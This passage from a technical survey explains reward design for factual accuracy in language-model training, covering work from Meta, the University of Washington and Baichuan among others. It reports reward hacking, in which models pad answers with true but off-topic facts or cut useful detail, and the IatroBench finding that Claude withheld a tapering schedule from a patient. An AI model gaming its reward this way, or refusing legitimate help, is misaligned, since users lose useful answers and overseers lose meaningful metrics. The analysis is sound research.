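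Running FActScore on every answer was too slow, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict its scores. A reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5 scored answers on unfamiliar subjects far too high. They avoided this by training one on answers from the base model they were fine-tuning, whose answers on unfamiliar subjects had mostly earned low scores. With this more conservative reward model, the share of true facts rose from 47% to 64% in biographies and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. The number of true facts did not fall, even on unfamiliar subjects, but the answers became less specific. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the original model named a fictional town and the two lead actresses, while the retrained one wrote only that the film was about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

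*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar reward, which gives 1 point for each correct claim and subtracts a small fixed amount for every claim, right or wrong. The deduction discourages claims that are likely to be wrong, but not safe claims that have little to do with the question, since each of those still raises the total reward.

Another way to handle unfamiliar details is to keep them and mark them as doubtful. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025), Wu, Ni and colleagues compared this with cutting them. They took human-written answers, estimated how uncertain a model was about each claim, and treated the most uncertain quarter as unfamiliar. They removed these claims in one version of the training data, and in the other they left the answers intact and added a closing section listing the doubtful claims.

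The experiments compared cutting with ordinary fine-tuning in 32 cases, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, different mixtures of training data, and two benchmarks. Cutting raised precision in all 32. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore truthfulness, rated the answers less informative in all 16 cases for Llama and 5 of the 16 for Qwen. In one typical case, Llama's precision on biographies rose from 47% to 64%, while its informativeness score fell from 26% to 13%.

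Flagging left precision and informativeness roughly unchanged, but the flags gave readers little help in telling which claims were false. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims the models flagged and the share of true claims they left alone. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. Even with the best possible cut-off, their uncertainty measure would have reached only 57% to 66%.

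A control experiment by Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, suggests how much precision can improve without selecting claims for truth. They had a model write about various people, kept the claims rated probably true based on its internal activity, and fine-tuned it on those. For Mistral 7B, precision on biographies rose from 30% to 77%, while the average answer shrank from 63 claims to 10.5 and refusals rose from 1% to 29%. When they kept claims at random instead, precision still rose to 53%, about half of the improvement, with 12.5 claims per answer and 28% refusals.

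### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in August 2025, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tried to build a reward that would not favour short or evasive answers. Most of them work at Meta, including three who had worked on *FLAME*. The team focused on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. These models did well at mathematics and programming but made more unsupported claims. On six benchmarks of long answers, DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning.

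The team started from Llama 3.1 8B. They had it write ten answers with reasoning to each of 3,000 synthetic questions, and used the most precise answer to each for supervised fine-tuning. This raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. They then applied GRPO with 4,000 further questions, using VeriScore as the verifier. By running VeriScore's steps in parallel, they cut its time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

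If S is the number of supported claims in an answer and T the number of all claims, the reward is

S ÷ (T + 1) + a × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The weights a and μ control how much detail and relevance count, and an answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator. An answer whose only claim is correct scores 0.50. Ten correct claims out of ten score 0.91, and fifty out of fifty score 0.98, whereas plain precision would score all three answers at 1. The added 1 therefore discourages one-sentence answers but adds little reward for going from ten claims to fifty.

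The second term rewards detail directly, but only slightly. With natural logarithms, doubling the number of supported claims raises the reward by as much as a precision gain of about 0.7 percentage points when a = 0.01, or about 7 points when a = 0.1.

For the third term, the starting model writes its own answer to the question and then judges whether that answer or the one being scored is better. It is told to compare quality and ignore whether the facts are correct. At μ = 0.1, winning this comparison adds as much to the reward as 10 points of precision.

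### What each part of the reward did

Chen and colleagues trained one model for each of several combinations of terms. The results below are averages over the six benchmarks. The win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Reward | a | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
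| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims and raised the number of supported ones, but the trained model's answers lost to the starting model's more often than not in comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Adding the detail term improved both factual measures again but lowered the win rate to 36.9%, the lowest of all the models. A developer who followed the usual advice to track the number of claims alongside precision would have chosen this model.

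Chen and colleagues found many general statements in its answers that were correct but had little to do with the question. In an extreme case from their early experiments, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then offered information on immigration law instead and gave a long series of correct facts about it. The answer scored well on precision and detail but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

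This is reward hacking, even though the verifier correctly marked the claims as supported. The case best fits extremal Goodhart. Among ordinary answers, one with forty supported claims is probably more useful than one with twenty, because both address the question. Training produced answers that strayed from the question, so more supported claims no longer meant a more useful answer. The case also matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis of incomplete proxies, with relevance as the omitted attribute. However, relevance did not fall to its lowest possible level. It would have if the model had answered every question by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article, a hypothetical case that Chen and colleagues describe.

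Compared with precision alone, adding the relevance term raised the win rate by 11 points, to above 50%, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and resulted in one fewer supported claim per answer. Adding a small reward for detail then produced four more supported claims per answer and lowered the win rate slightly. With the larger weight on detail, the model wrote 88% more supported claims than the starting model, but the win rate fell below 50% again. Chen and colleagues consider either of the two settings with a win rate above 50% reasonable. Their main model uses a = 0, so it has no explicit reward for detail.

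They also trained a model with DPO on pairs of answers whose precision differed by at least 10 points. More precise answers tend to be shorter, and DPO can train a model to prefer short answers regardless of precision, so they used only pairs in which the answers' lengths differed by no more than about 10%.

| | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
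| After DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| After GRPO with relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The last two models have about the same precision, although their win rates differ by almost 17 points. Matching the lengths had kept DPO from shortening the answers, but not from making them worse in other ways. The two models differ in both training method and reward, since the DPO pairs did not account for relevance. GRPO without the relevance term had a win rate of 43.5%, so about two thirds of the difference in win rate comes from that term.

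Results also varied somewhat across question sets. On Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, the GRPO model's precision rose from 22% to 55% and its supported claims from 8 to 20, but its win rate was only 47%.

### Why the answers did not get shorter

Chen and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for precision will learn to write short answers with few details. Supervised fine-tuning on the most precise answers did reduce detail. But when reinforcement learning rewarded precision alone, the number of supported claims rose from 17.5 to 30, compared with 23.5 for the original model.

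One possible reason is the 1 added to the denominator, which removes the advantage of the shortest answers. A single correct claim scores 0.50, about the same as an answer with the starting model's averages of 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims. But an answer with ten correct claims and no errors would score 0.91, well above the trained model's average of about 0.7, so the model could still have raised its score substantially with shorter answers.

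A likelier explanation, which Chen and colleagues did not test, is that adding safe claims also raises precision. An extra claim raises S ÷ (T + 1) on average whenever its chance of being right is higher than the answer's current score. Early in training that score was below 0.6, so almost any well-known fact would have helped, and such facts are easy to find if they need not be about the question. For example, an answer with 10 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.48. Deleting five unsupported claims raises the score to 0.63, while adding fifteen claims that are certain to be supported raises it to 0.69.

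This would also explain why the detail term improved precision, which Chen and colleagues call counterintuitive. Rewarding a model for more supported claims pushes it towards general truths, which make errors a smaller share of its claims. The instructions used to produce the first training examples may also have contributed, since they called for as many specific details as possible.

Some of the added detail was surely real. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model invented a riot and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model dropped these claims and added the hospital's address and its role in the history of insulin coma therapy. It also gave the founding date and the address twice each, and added that the hospital's location made it easily accessible to a large population.

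### How far to trust the result

Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers in the Meta experiment, citing the cost, and they acknowledge that training may have adapted the model to VeriScore's quirks. They verified claims with different models in training and in the final evaluation, which gives some protection against this. But both versions extract claims and check them against Google results in the same way, so an error in that procedure could raise both scores.

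The relevance term depends on a model's judgment, so it is another proxy. During training the judge was the 8-billion-parameter starting model, and the improvement held up when GPT-4o judged the final answers. But GPT-4o's preferences are also only a proxy for usefulness. In the same tests, it preferred the reasoning model QwQ 32B to its non-reasoning counterpart in 68% of comparisons, although QwQ's precision was 38% and the counterpart's was 51%. An answer can evidently win such a comparison while containing more unsupported claims. The win rate is useful here because it shows a fault that precision misses, but training hard on it alone would probably bring back the long, error-filled answers that Lin and colleagues saw.

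Others have had mixed success with the same approach. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a shorter run of 400 steps, in which precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a set of everyday factual questions, about a tenth of the gains originally published. The level of detail fell. The run was too short to refute the original result, but it shows that the reward's slight preference for longer answers doesn't guarantee more detail.

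*Only Say What You Know* includes reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward as one of its baselines and reports VeriScore's combined measure of precision and recall. The average over five benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, the model Chen and colleagues had used, but changed by between −0.7 and +1.7 points for three newer Qwen models. The method may help most with models that make more unsupported claims to begin with, or its settings may suit Llama better.

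### Rewarding the facts a question calls for

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Baidu tried to reward relevant content more directly. They made a checklist of facts for each training question by having the base model answer it eight times, checking the claims against Wikipedia, and keeping the supported ones after removing duplicates and unimportant items. During training, an answer earned a reward for covering the checklist and for getting the items it covered right. A separate reward model estimated how truthful the answer's claims were on average, which is close to a reward for precision.

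The table shows the results of training Qwen 2.5 14B with each part. Recall here measures how close an answer comes to 32 supported claims. LongWiki, LongFact and Factory are benchmarks for long answers.

| Reward | Precision, LongWiki | Recall, LongWiki | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | | |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% | 15.3% |
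| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% | 65.5% |

In this experiment, rewarding truthfulness alone produced the loss of detail that Chen and colleagues had warned about. The win rate fell even though every version of the reward included a small term for general quality, and it fell much further than in their experiment. The win rates in the other rows are high partly because the opponent was a base model that had not been trained to answer users. The checklist alone slightly lowered precision, and combining it with the truthfulness reward lost 17 of the 29 points that the truthfulness reward had gained.

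A checklist makes it harder to earn rewards with facts about immigration law when the question is about Leon Wildes, provided the list is about him. But Li and colleagues built their lists from facts the base model had produced, so an important fact missing from all eight answers earned nothing. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead takes its reference facts from documents retrieved for each question and measures how many of the important ones an answer includes. It uses this measure for evaluation, not as a reward. Such a measure can detect an omission that neither the model nor a count of its supported claims would reveal, as long as the retrieved documents contain the missing fact.

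## Rewarding only answers that contain no error

If a reward gives points for each supported claim, a model can raise its score by adding claims nobody asked for. Meta's team addressed this by adding a relevance term to the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University, removed partial credit instead. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, they gave an answer 1 point if a verifier found no error in it and 0 otherwise. They used this reward to train the open reasoning models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

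### What counts as an error

The training questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. For each question, the team used the answer recorded in WildChat as a Google query and stored up to ten web pages. During training, a search step picked the eight passages from these pages that were closest to the model's new answer, and Qwen3-32B compared the whole answer with them in one pass. This had two to four times the throughput of checking claim by claim with VeriScore.

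The verifier checks whether the passages contradict an answer, not whether they support it. Its instructions don't count omissions as errors, or statements that the passages don't mention. VeriScore would count such statements as unsupported. In the sample of 320 claims that Song and colleagues had annotated, search results supported 55% and contradicted only 3%. If those rates applied to each claim independently, an answer with ten claims would have a 75% chance of containing no contradicted claims, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of having every claim supported.

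This leniency helps training work. The team used GRPO, which learns only from differences in score between answers to the same question. They sampled eight answers per question, and if all eight score 0, the model learns nothing from that question. In the example above, this would happen with 98% of questions if every claim needed support, and almost never if claims only had to avoid being contradicted. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, recommends continuous rewards wherever possible because a binary reward gives training no direction when every attempt fails.

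### Padding earns nothing, but cutting still pays

Adding well-known facts to an answer raises its precision even if every error stays in, and models learn to do this. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduced Meta's method, 36% of the resulting biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt.

Under the binary reward, a padded answer that contains an error still scores 0. It can score 1 only if the model corrects or removes every error, and adding facts to an answer that already scores 1 can't raise its score. Chen, Asai and colleagues therefore expected the binary reward to be harder to exploit, and also less sensitive to changes of style that can shift a graded score.

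However, the binary reward gives a model more reason to say less. Adding a claim can never make an answer more likely to be free of errors, and adding one that might be wrong makes the answer less likely to be. The table uses the earlier example of a model with ten claims to make, whose chance of being right falls from 95% for the first claim to 50% for the tenth. It assumes that the errors are independent and that the verifier catches all of them.

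| Claims kept | Precision | Chance of an error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.5% | 3% |
| 6 | 82.5% | 31% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |

Cutting the answer from ten claims to one raises its precision by 22.5 points but its expected binary reward by 92 points. "I don't know" also scores 1, since it contradicts nothing. A full answer never scores higher than an empty one, so only the KL penalty discourages empty answers.

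### Results on long answers

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared the binary reward with several other ways of training the same model. The unsupported share in the table is the share of claims that retrieved evidence did not support, averaged over biographies and a set of questions on varied subjects. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to everyday requests with those of a fixed opponent, so the win rate does not start at 50%. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and the win rate is corrected for length.

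| Training of Qwen3-8B | Unsupported share | AlpacaEval win rate | Average of ten usefulness benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 54.7% | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 55.7% | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.0% | 61.2 |
| Reward for overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0% | 60.6 |
| Graded VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2% | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9% | 62.2 |

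The graded and binary rewards both cut the share of unsupported claims by about a third or more, but the graded reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while the binary reward lowered it by less than one. The average of the ten benchmarks largely hides the larger drop, because most of them test skills such as mathematics and programming, where scores barely moved. In the examples that Chen, Asai and colleagues examined, the model trained on VeriScore gave vaguer descriptions.

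The smaller model showed the same pattern less strongly. The graded reward lowered its unsupported share from 66.2% to 46.9% and its AlpacaEval win rate from 41.7% to 38.4%. The binary reward lowered the unsupported share further, to 37.7%, and raised the win rate slightly, to 43.0%.

The binary reward made answers shorter. Biographies by the 8B model shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. Unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0, while supported claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. If the model had dropped claims at random, only about four supported ones would have remained.

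These gains are unlikely to come only from quirks of the training verifier, because the final evaluation used different models and required support for each claim, not just the absence of a contradiction.

The comparison between the two rewards is less well controlled. The graded reward appears to have been VeriScore alone, without the relevance term that raised the win rate above 50% in Meta's experiment. The team also stopped the graded run after 1,000 steps because usefulness was falling, while other runs typically lasted 2,000. A longer graded run might have matched the binary reward on unsupported claims, though probably with an even lower AlpacaEval score.

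### Three variants that did worse

To find out which part of the design mattered, Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three other rewards. One was also binary, giving 1 point to answers with a VeriScore above 0.5 and 0 to the rest, but it made the model less useful. They attributed this to VeriScore's sensitivity to style. Padding may also have contributed, because an answer with four supported claims out of ten fails this test but passes once the model adds three safe facts.

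Another variant kept the lenient standard but rewarded the model for the share of claims that the documents did not contradict. The model then produced correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. In the third variant, the same verifier rated answers from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles that earned higher ratings.

The successful version combined a yes-or-no score with a test for contradictions, neither of which was enough alone. It rewarded an answer only if the whole answer contained no errors.

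The binary reward still doesn't penalise irrelevance. The stored documents concern the original question, so an answer about another subject will probably not contradict them and can score 1. Unlike a graded reward, though, the binary reward gives no extra credit for going off topic. The same applies to an invented detail that no stored document mentions.

### Fewer wrong answers, and slightly fewer right ones

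Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested the model on short questions from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying popularity, and GPQA, which has graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. They prompted the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. In a separate test of forced-answer accuracy, the model had to give its best guess.

The table reconstructs the results for the 8B model from the reported error rates, abstentions and accuracy when answering. All figures except accuracy when answering are shares of all questions.

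| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Forced-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 40.2% | 20.6% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 49.4% | 48.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 60.9% | 48.8% |

The error rate fell by 44.4 percentage points on PopQA and 21.7 on GPQA. Accuracy across all questions also fell, by 2.4 and 4.6 points. Someone who measured accuracy only on the questions the model attempted would see large improvements on both tests and miss that the model now gives fewer right answers.

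When forced to answer, the model was as accurate after training as before, so it had kept its knowledge but was providing less of it.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how often the model declined questions it could have answered correctly. On PopQA, forcing an answer raised accuracy from 18.0% to 20.6%. If the model's other answers stayed the same, it would have been right on about 5% of the questions it declined. On GPQA, the same calculation gives 17%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the estimate is only approximate. Still, it suggests that the model mostly abstained when it didn't know the answer.

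Whether the reduction in errors justified the loss of right answers depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, training improved the PopQA score for any λ above about 0.05. On GPQA, λ must exceed about 0.21, because a larger share of the new abstentions replaced right answers.

The 4B model's error rate also fell, from 82.2% to 46.6% on PopQA and from 55.1% to 37.3% on GPQA. The model's forced-answer accuracy stayed at 16.4% on PopQA but fell from 44.2% to 42.6% on GPQA.

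### What the KL penalty adds

The model abstained selectively, even though "I don't know" earns as much as a correct answer and is far easier to give. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains mathematically how a KL penalty can produce this result. A binary reward alone gives every error-free model the same score, even one that always gives the same answer. With a KL penalty, as its weight β approaches zero, the best solution approaches the starting model with its erroneous answers filtered out. The remaining answers keep their relative probabilities.

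The ICML 2026 version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* includes a similar theoretical result, in which how often the model answers a question correctly or abstains depends on how often it did each before training. If it was right 20% of the time, wrong 75% and abstained 5%, filtering out the errors leaves it right 80% of the time and abstaining 20%. If it was right only 0.5% of the time and abstained 5%, it ends up abstaining 91% of the time. The method therefore needs a starting model that sometimes abstains, as Qwen3 does.

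Filtering preserves the relative probabilities of error-free answers, but it still reduces detail, because short answers are more often free of errors. Suppose a model gives the ten-claim answer from the earlier table 90% of the time and the three-claim answer 10% of the time. After filtering, the three-claim answer makes up 71% of its answers.

When Chen, Asai and colleagues set β to 0.001 in a separate test, the model gave brief, uninformative answers that had few unsupported claims but did worse on AlpacaEval. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. In theory, the exact value of β should hardly matter once it is small, because the ideal solution multiplies the odds of an error-free answer by e^(1/β), which is astronomically large at both values.

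The paper does not name the model in this test, but it was probably the 4B one. The paper's main 4B model used β = 0.003. The 8B model used 0.001, the value that failed in the test, and still kept its AlpacaEval score. A value that is safe for one model may therefore be too low for another.

Dymetman argues that such failures occur because a real network usually cannot reproduce the ideal filtered model exactly, so training selects among approximations. In a toy example with five possible answers, one candidate is error-free 93% of the time and has nearly the same mix of answers as the filtered model, while another is error-free 98% of the time but gives one particular answer 88% of the time. If the penalty is weak enough, training selects the second. A language model trained in the same way may likewise end up giving only a few safe answers.

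The stronger penalty may also have helped by keeping the model closer to its starting point, as early stopping would. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Measuring usefulness during training

The team also had a rule to stop training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any usefulness benchmark. Neither of the final binary models lost as much as 5% of its starting score on any of the ten benchmarks, so the rule may not have affected them. The rule and the KL test were still part of the protection because both relied on measuring something other than errors. Without AlpacaEval, the empty answers at β = 0.001 would have looked like progress. However, the benchmarks used to decide when to stop also supplied the final usefulness scores, so those scores may be slightly too high.

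A later comparison by another team suggests the gains may depend on such settings. *Only Say What You Know* used the binary reward as a baseline and scored the results with VeriScore's combined measure of precision and recall. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 61.5 to 68.1, but Qwen3-8B rose only from 65.6 to 65.8, and Qwen3-4B fell from 60.6 to 59.7. For every model tested, the binary and graded rewards produced scores within 0.7 points of each other.

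On biographies, Qwen3-8B's score rose by 0.15 points. The claim counts that Chen, Asai and colleagues reported for the same model would imply a rise from about 35 to 51, if 20 supported claims count as full recall. The reward evidently changed the model much less in this comparison. But VeriScore does not measure relevance, so the result does not show whether the binary reward better preserves usefulness.

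### Stricter versions of the same reward

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Peking University and Xiaomi used a stricter verifier and no KL penalty. They gave a long answer 1 point only if reference documents supported every claim in it, and deducted up to 0.2 points if it contained little information. The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Qwen3-4B, calculated from the reported totals and precision.

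| | Supported, before | Supported, after | Unsupported, before | Unsupported, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| LongFact | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

Biographies improved on both counts, although the trained model refused to answer about 30% of the biography questions. On the other two tasks, where most claims were already supported, training removed about three supported claims for every unsupported one. An otherwise accurate answer gets no reward if it contains a single error, so training still pushed the model to cut claims.

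The same team studied this problem directly in a later paper, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They wrote a checklist for each question of the points a good answer should cover, and trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. In early runs with the Llama model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the team added a penalty for answers too short to judge.

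They compared an all-or-nothing reward with two softer ones. One added small bonuses for detail and relevance, much like Meta's reward. The other, a mixed reward, put 50% of its weight on having no unsupported sentence, 40% on the checklist and 10% on beating the starting model's answer.

| | Qwen: error-free answers | Qwen: checklist score | Qwen: factual sentences | Llama: error-free answers | Llama: checklist score | Llama: factual sentences |
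|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| All or nothing | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| With detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 |
| Mixed reward | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

The all-or-nothing reward produced the most error-free answers, but its answers left out more of what people had asked for, especially with Llama. The bonuses for detail and relevance helped Qwen but did little for Llama. The all-or-nothing reward also hurt performance on tasks that have little to do with facts. It lowered Qwen's win rate on creative writing from 20.8% to 10.8%, whereas the mixed reward raised it to 29.2%.

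With the mixed reward, an answer that contains an error can earn credit for covering the right points. Both models covered more of the checklist and gave more error-free answers than before training. However, the gain in error-free answers was only about 30% as large as with the all-or-nothing reward for Qwen, and a little under 60% as large for Llama.

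## Penalising unsupported medical claims without losing clinical content

Omissions from medical answers can harm patients, which is a strong reason to reward an answer for what it covers as well as for avoiding errors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 20 language models and 4 clinical search tools on cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Individual models' recommendations risked it in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so a developer who counted only those claims would have ranked "do nothing" first.

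In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) connects such omissions with Goodhart's law. If training punishes harmful statements heavily and omissions hardly at all, a model does best to refuse when it is unsure. One test question came from a patient who had taken the sedative alprazolam for three years, had ten days of pills left and could not see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Anthropic's Claude Opus warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription, but in all five attempts it refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, it gave one every time.

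The Chinese company Baichuan tried to penalise unsupported claims without encouraging omissions. *Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) describes a medical model with 235 billion parameters, trained with one grader for clinical quality and another for factual accuracy.

### A rubric and a fact verifier

The clinical grader uses a rubric, a list of criteria generated for each question. Every criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, positive for something a good answer does and negative for a fault. A language model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the task reward q is

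q = (sum of the weights of criteria met − sum of all negative weights) ÷ sum of all weights, ignoring signs

Suppose a question has three criteria: telling the patient to go to hospital (+10), asking how long the pain has lasted (+5) and recommending a drug the patient is allergic to (−5). An answer that only sends the patient to hospital earns 10 points for that and 5 for not recommending the drug, so it scores 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. An empty answer earns only the 5 points for not recommending the drug and scores 0.25, so omissions substantially lower the score.

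The fact verifier splits the answer into claims, as FActScore does. A search agent then consults sources such as clinical guidelines until it has enough evidence, and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain.

### How a rubric can encourage invented details

The company's previous model, Baichuan-M2, learned mainly from rubrics. Once it met the common criteria, it could gain more points only by adding rarer clinical details, which increased the risk of unsupported claims. If no criterion penalises wrong details, the model can expect a higher score from including any rare detail that might satisfy one more criterion, however unsure it is.

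*Baichuan-M2* (2025) reported that rubric training produced answers that tried to "cover everything". The team responded by adding a bonus for short answers, worth about 0.13 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. It applied the bonus only when about four fifths of the answers sampled for a question had passed a quality threshold, and never to the lowest-scoring fifth. These conditions kept the model from shifting towards short, poor answers, but they did not check facts. The team also dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning so that it would not limit reward gains.

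For M3, the team also changed the rubrics. The earlier model had padded its answers, used defensive templates and invented details. The team blamed this on rubrics written from the question alone, which a model can learn to predict. An AI agent now looks for hidden defects in high-scoring answers and drafts new criteria, which clinical experts review. Each new criterion stays in use only while the model often violates it.

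### Two ways to exploit a simple penalty

The obvious way to combine the graders is to subtract a penalty from the task reward:

reward = q − c × (unsupported claims ÷ all claims)

Here c is the penalty's weight, and unsupported claims include refuted and uncertain ones. The team expected models to exploit this formula in two ways.

One is dilution, which means padding an answer with safe facts. Meta's team had countered this with a relevance term. If 4 of an answer's 20 claims are unsupported and c = 1, adding 20 true but trivial statements raises the reward by 0.10.

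The model may also become too cautious and shorten its answers to avoid the penalty. The task reward discourages this, but a poor answer may have few rubric points to lose. A model that is still learning to reason about difficult cases could therefore end up saying little.

### Weighting the claims

Against dilution, the team first groups claims with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, so repeating a true statement in other words gains nothing. It then gives each remaining claim a weight w and replaces the simple share with a weighted one:

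h = total weight of unsupported claims ÷ total weight of all claims

Suppose an answer makes five distinct claims with weights of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 4. If only one claim with a weight of 0.8 is unsupported, h = 0.20. If only the claim with a weight of 0.6 is unsupported, h = 0.15.

The weights are meant to penalise errors in a core diagnosis more heavily than errors in marginal remarks, but the formula doesn't measure clinical importance directly. It converts the claim and each sentence of the answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then sets w to the claim's highest similarity to any of those sentences. A trivial remark that has a sentence to itself will therefore get a weight close to 1, while a far more important error, such as a wrong dose in a long sentence about several drugs, may get a lower one.

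The formula also lets a model lower h by adding distinct facts. In the example, adding four unrelated true statements, each with a weight of 1, would cut h from 0.20 to 0.10. Only the rubric can discourage this, if it has a criterion against padding.

### Scaling the penalty by clinical quality

To avoid excessive caution, the team multiplies the penalty by a gate g that depends on the task reward:

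g = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−50(q − 0.85)))
reward = q − g × h

The gate is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It is 0.007 at q = 0.75, 0.5 at q = 0.85 and 0.993 at q = 0.95. The team chose this range after examining the distribution of task rewards. Like the earlier bonus for short answers, the penalty takes effect only once the answer is good enough.

The table compares the gated reward with a fixed penalty (c = 1, with the same weighted share) for a weak and a strong answer. In both cases, the model can remove every unsupported claim, but doing so lowers clinical quality somewhat. The numbers are illustrative.

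| | q | h | g | Reward, fixed penalty | Reward, gated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak answer | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weak answer, cut | 0.45 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Strong answer | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Strong answer, cut | 0.88 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Removing errors raises the reward for both answers under the fixed penalty, but only for the strong answer under the gated penalty. With the gated penalty, the weak answer has to become more competent before removing its errors raises its reward.

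This also means that training does almost nothing to discourage errors in the weakest answers, unless the rubric catches them. If a model never reaches 0.75 on a difficult kind of question, its unsupported claims there go unpenalised, and these may be the cases where a patient most needs protection. *Baichuan-M3* does not report error rates by answer quality.

The formula also implies that a better answer can earn less, because the gate can make the penalty grow faster than the task reward when q is between 0.75 and 0.95. With h fixed at 0.20, an answer with q = 0.80 earns 0.78, while one with q = 0.90 earns only 0.72. The reward dips like this whenever h is above 0.08. A model would earn more by removing its errors than by keeping q low, but one that can't find its errors has an incentive to keep q just below the range where they are penalised.

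### What the penalty cost on HealthBench

The team compared three rewards, starting from the same partly trained model. It measured clinical quality with OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 doctors. With the task reward alone, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68, but the rate of unsupported claims rose to 8%. A fixed penalty lowered that rate but severely reduced the score, as the team had expected. The weighted and gated penalty lowered the rate to about 3.5%, with a score of about 0.665.

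That score was close to the unpenalised run's starting score, so the penalty seems to have prevented most of the improvement that training would otherwise have brought. The experiment also introduced the weights and the gate together, so it supports the combination over a fixed penalty but can't show how much each part contributed. Given how the weights work, the gate may well have contributed most of the benefit.

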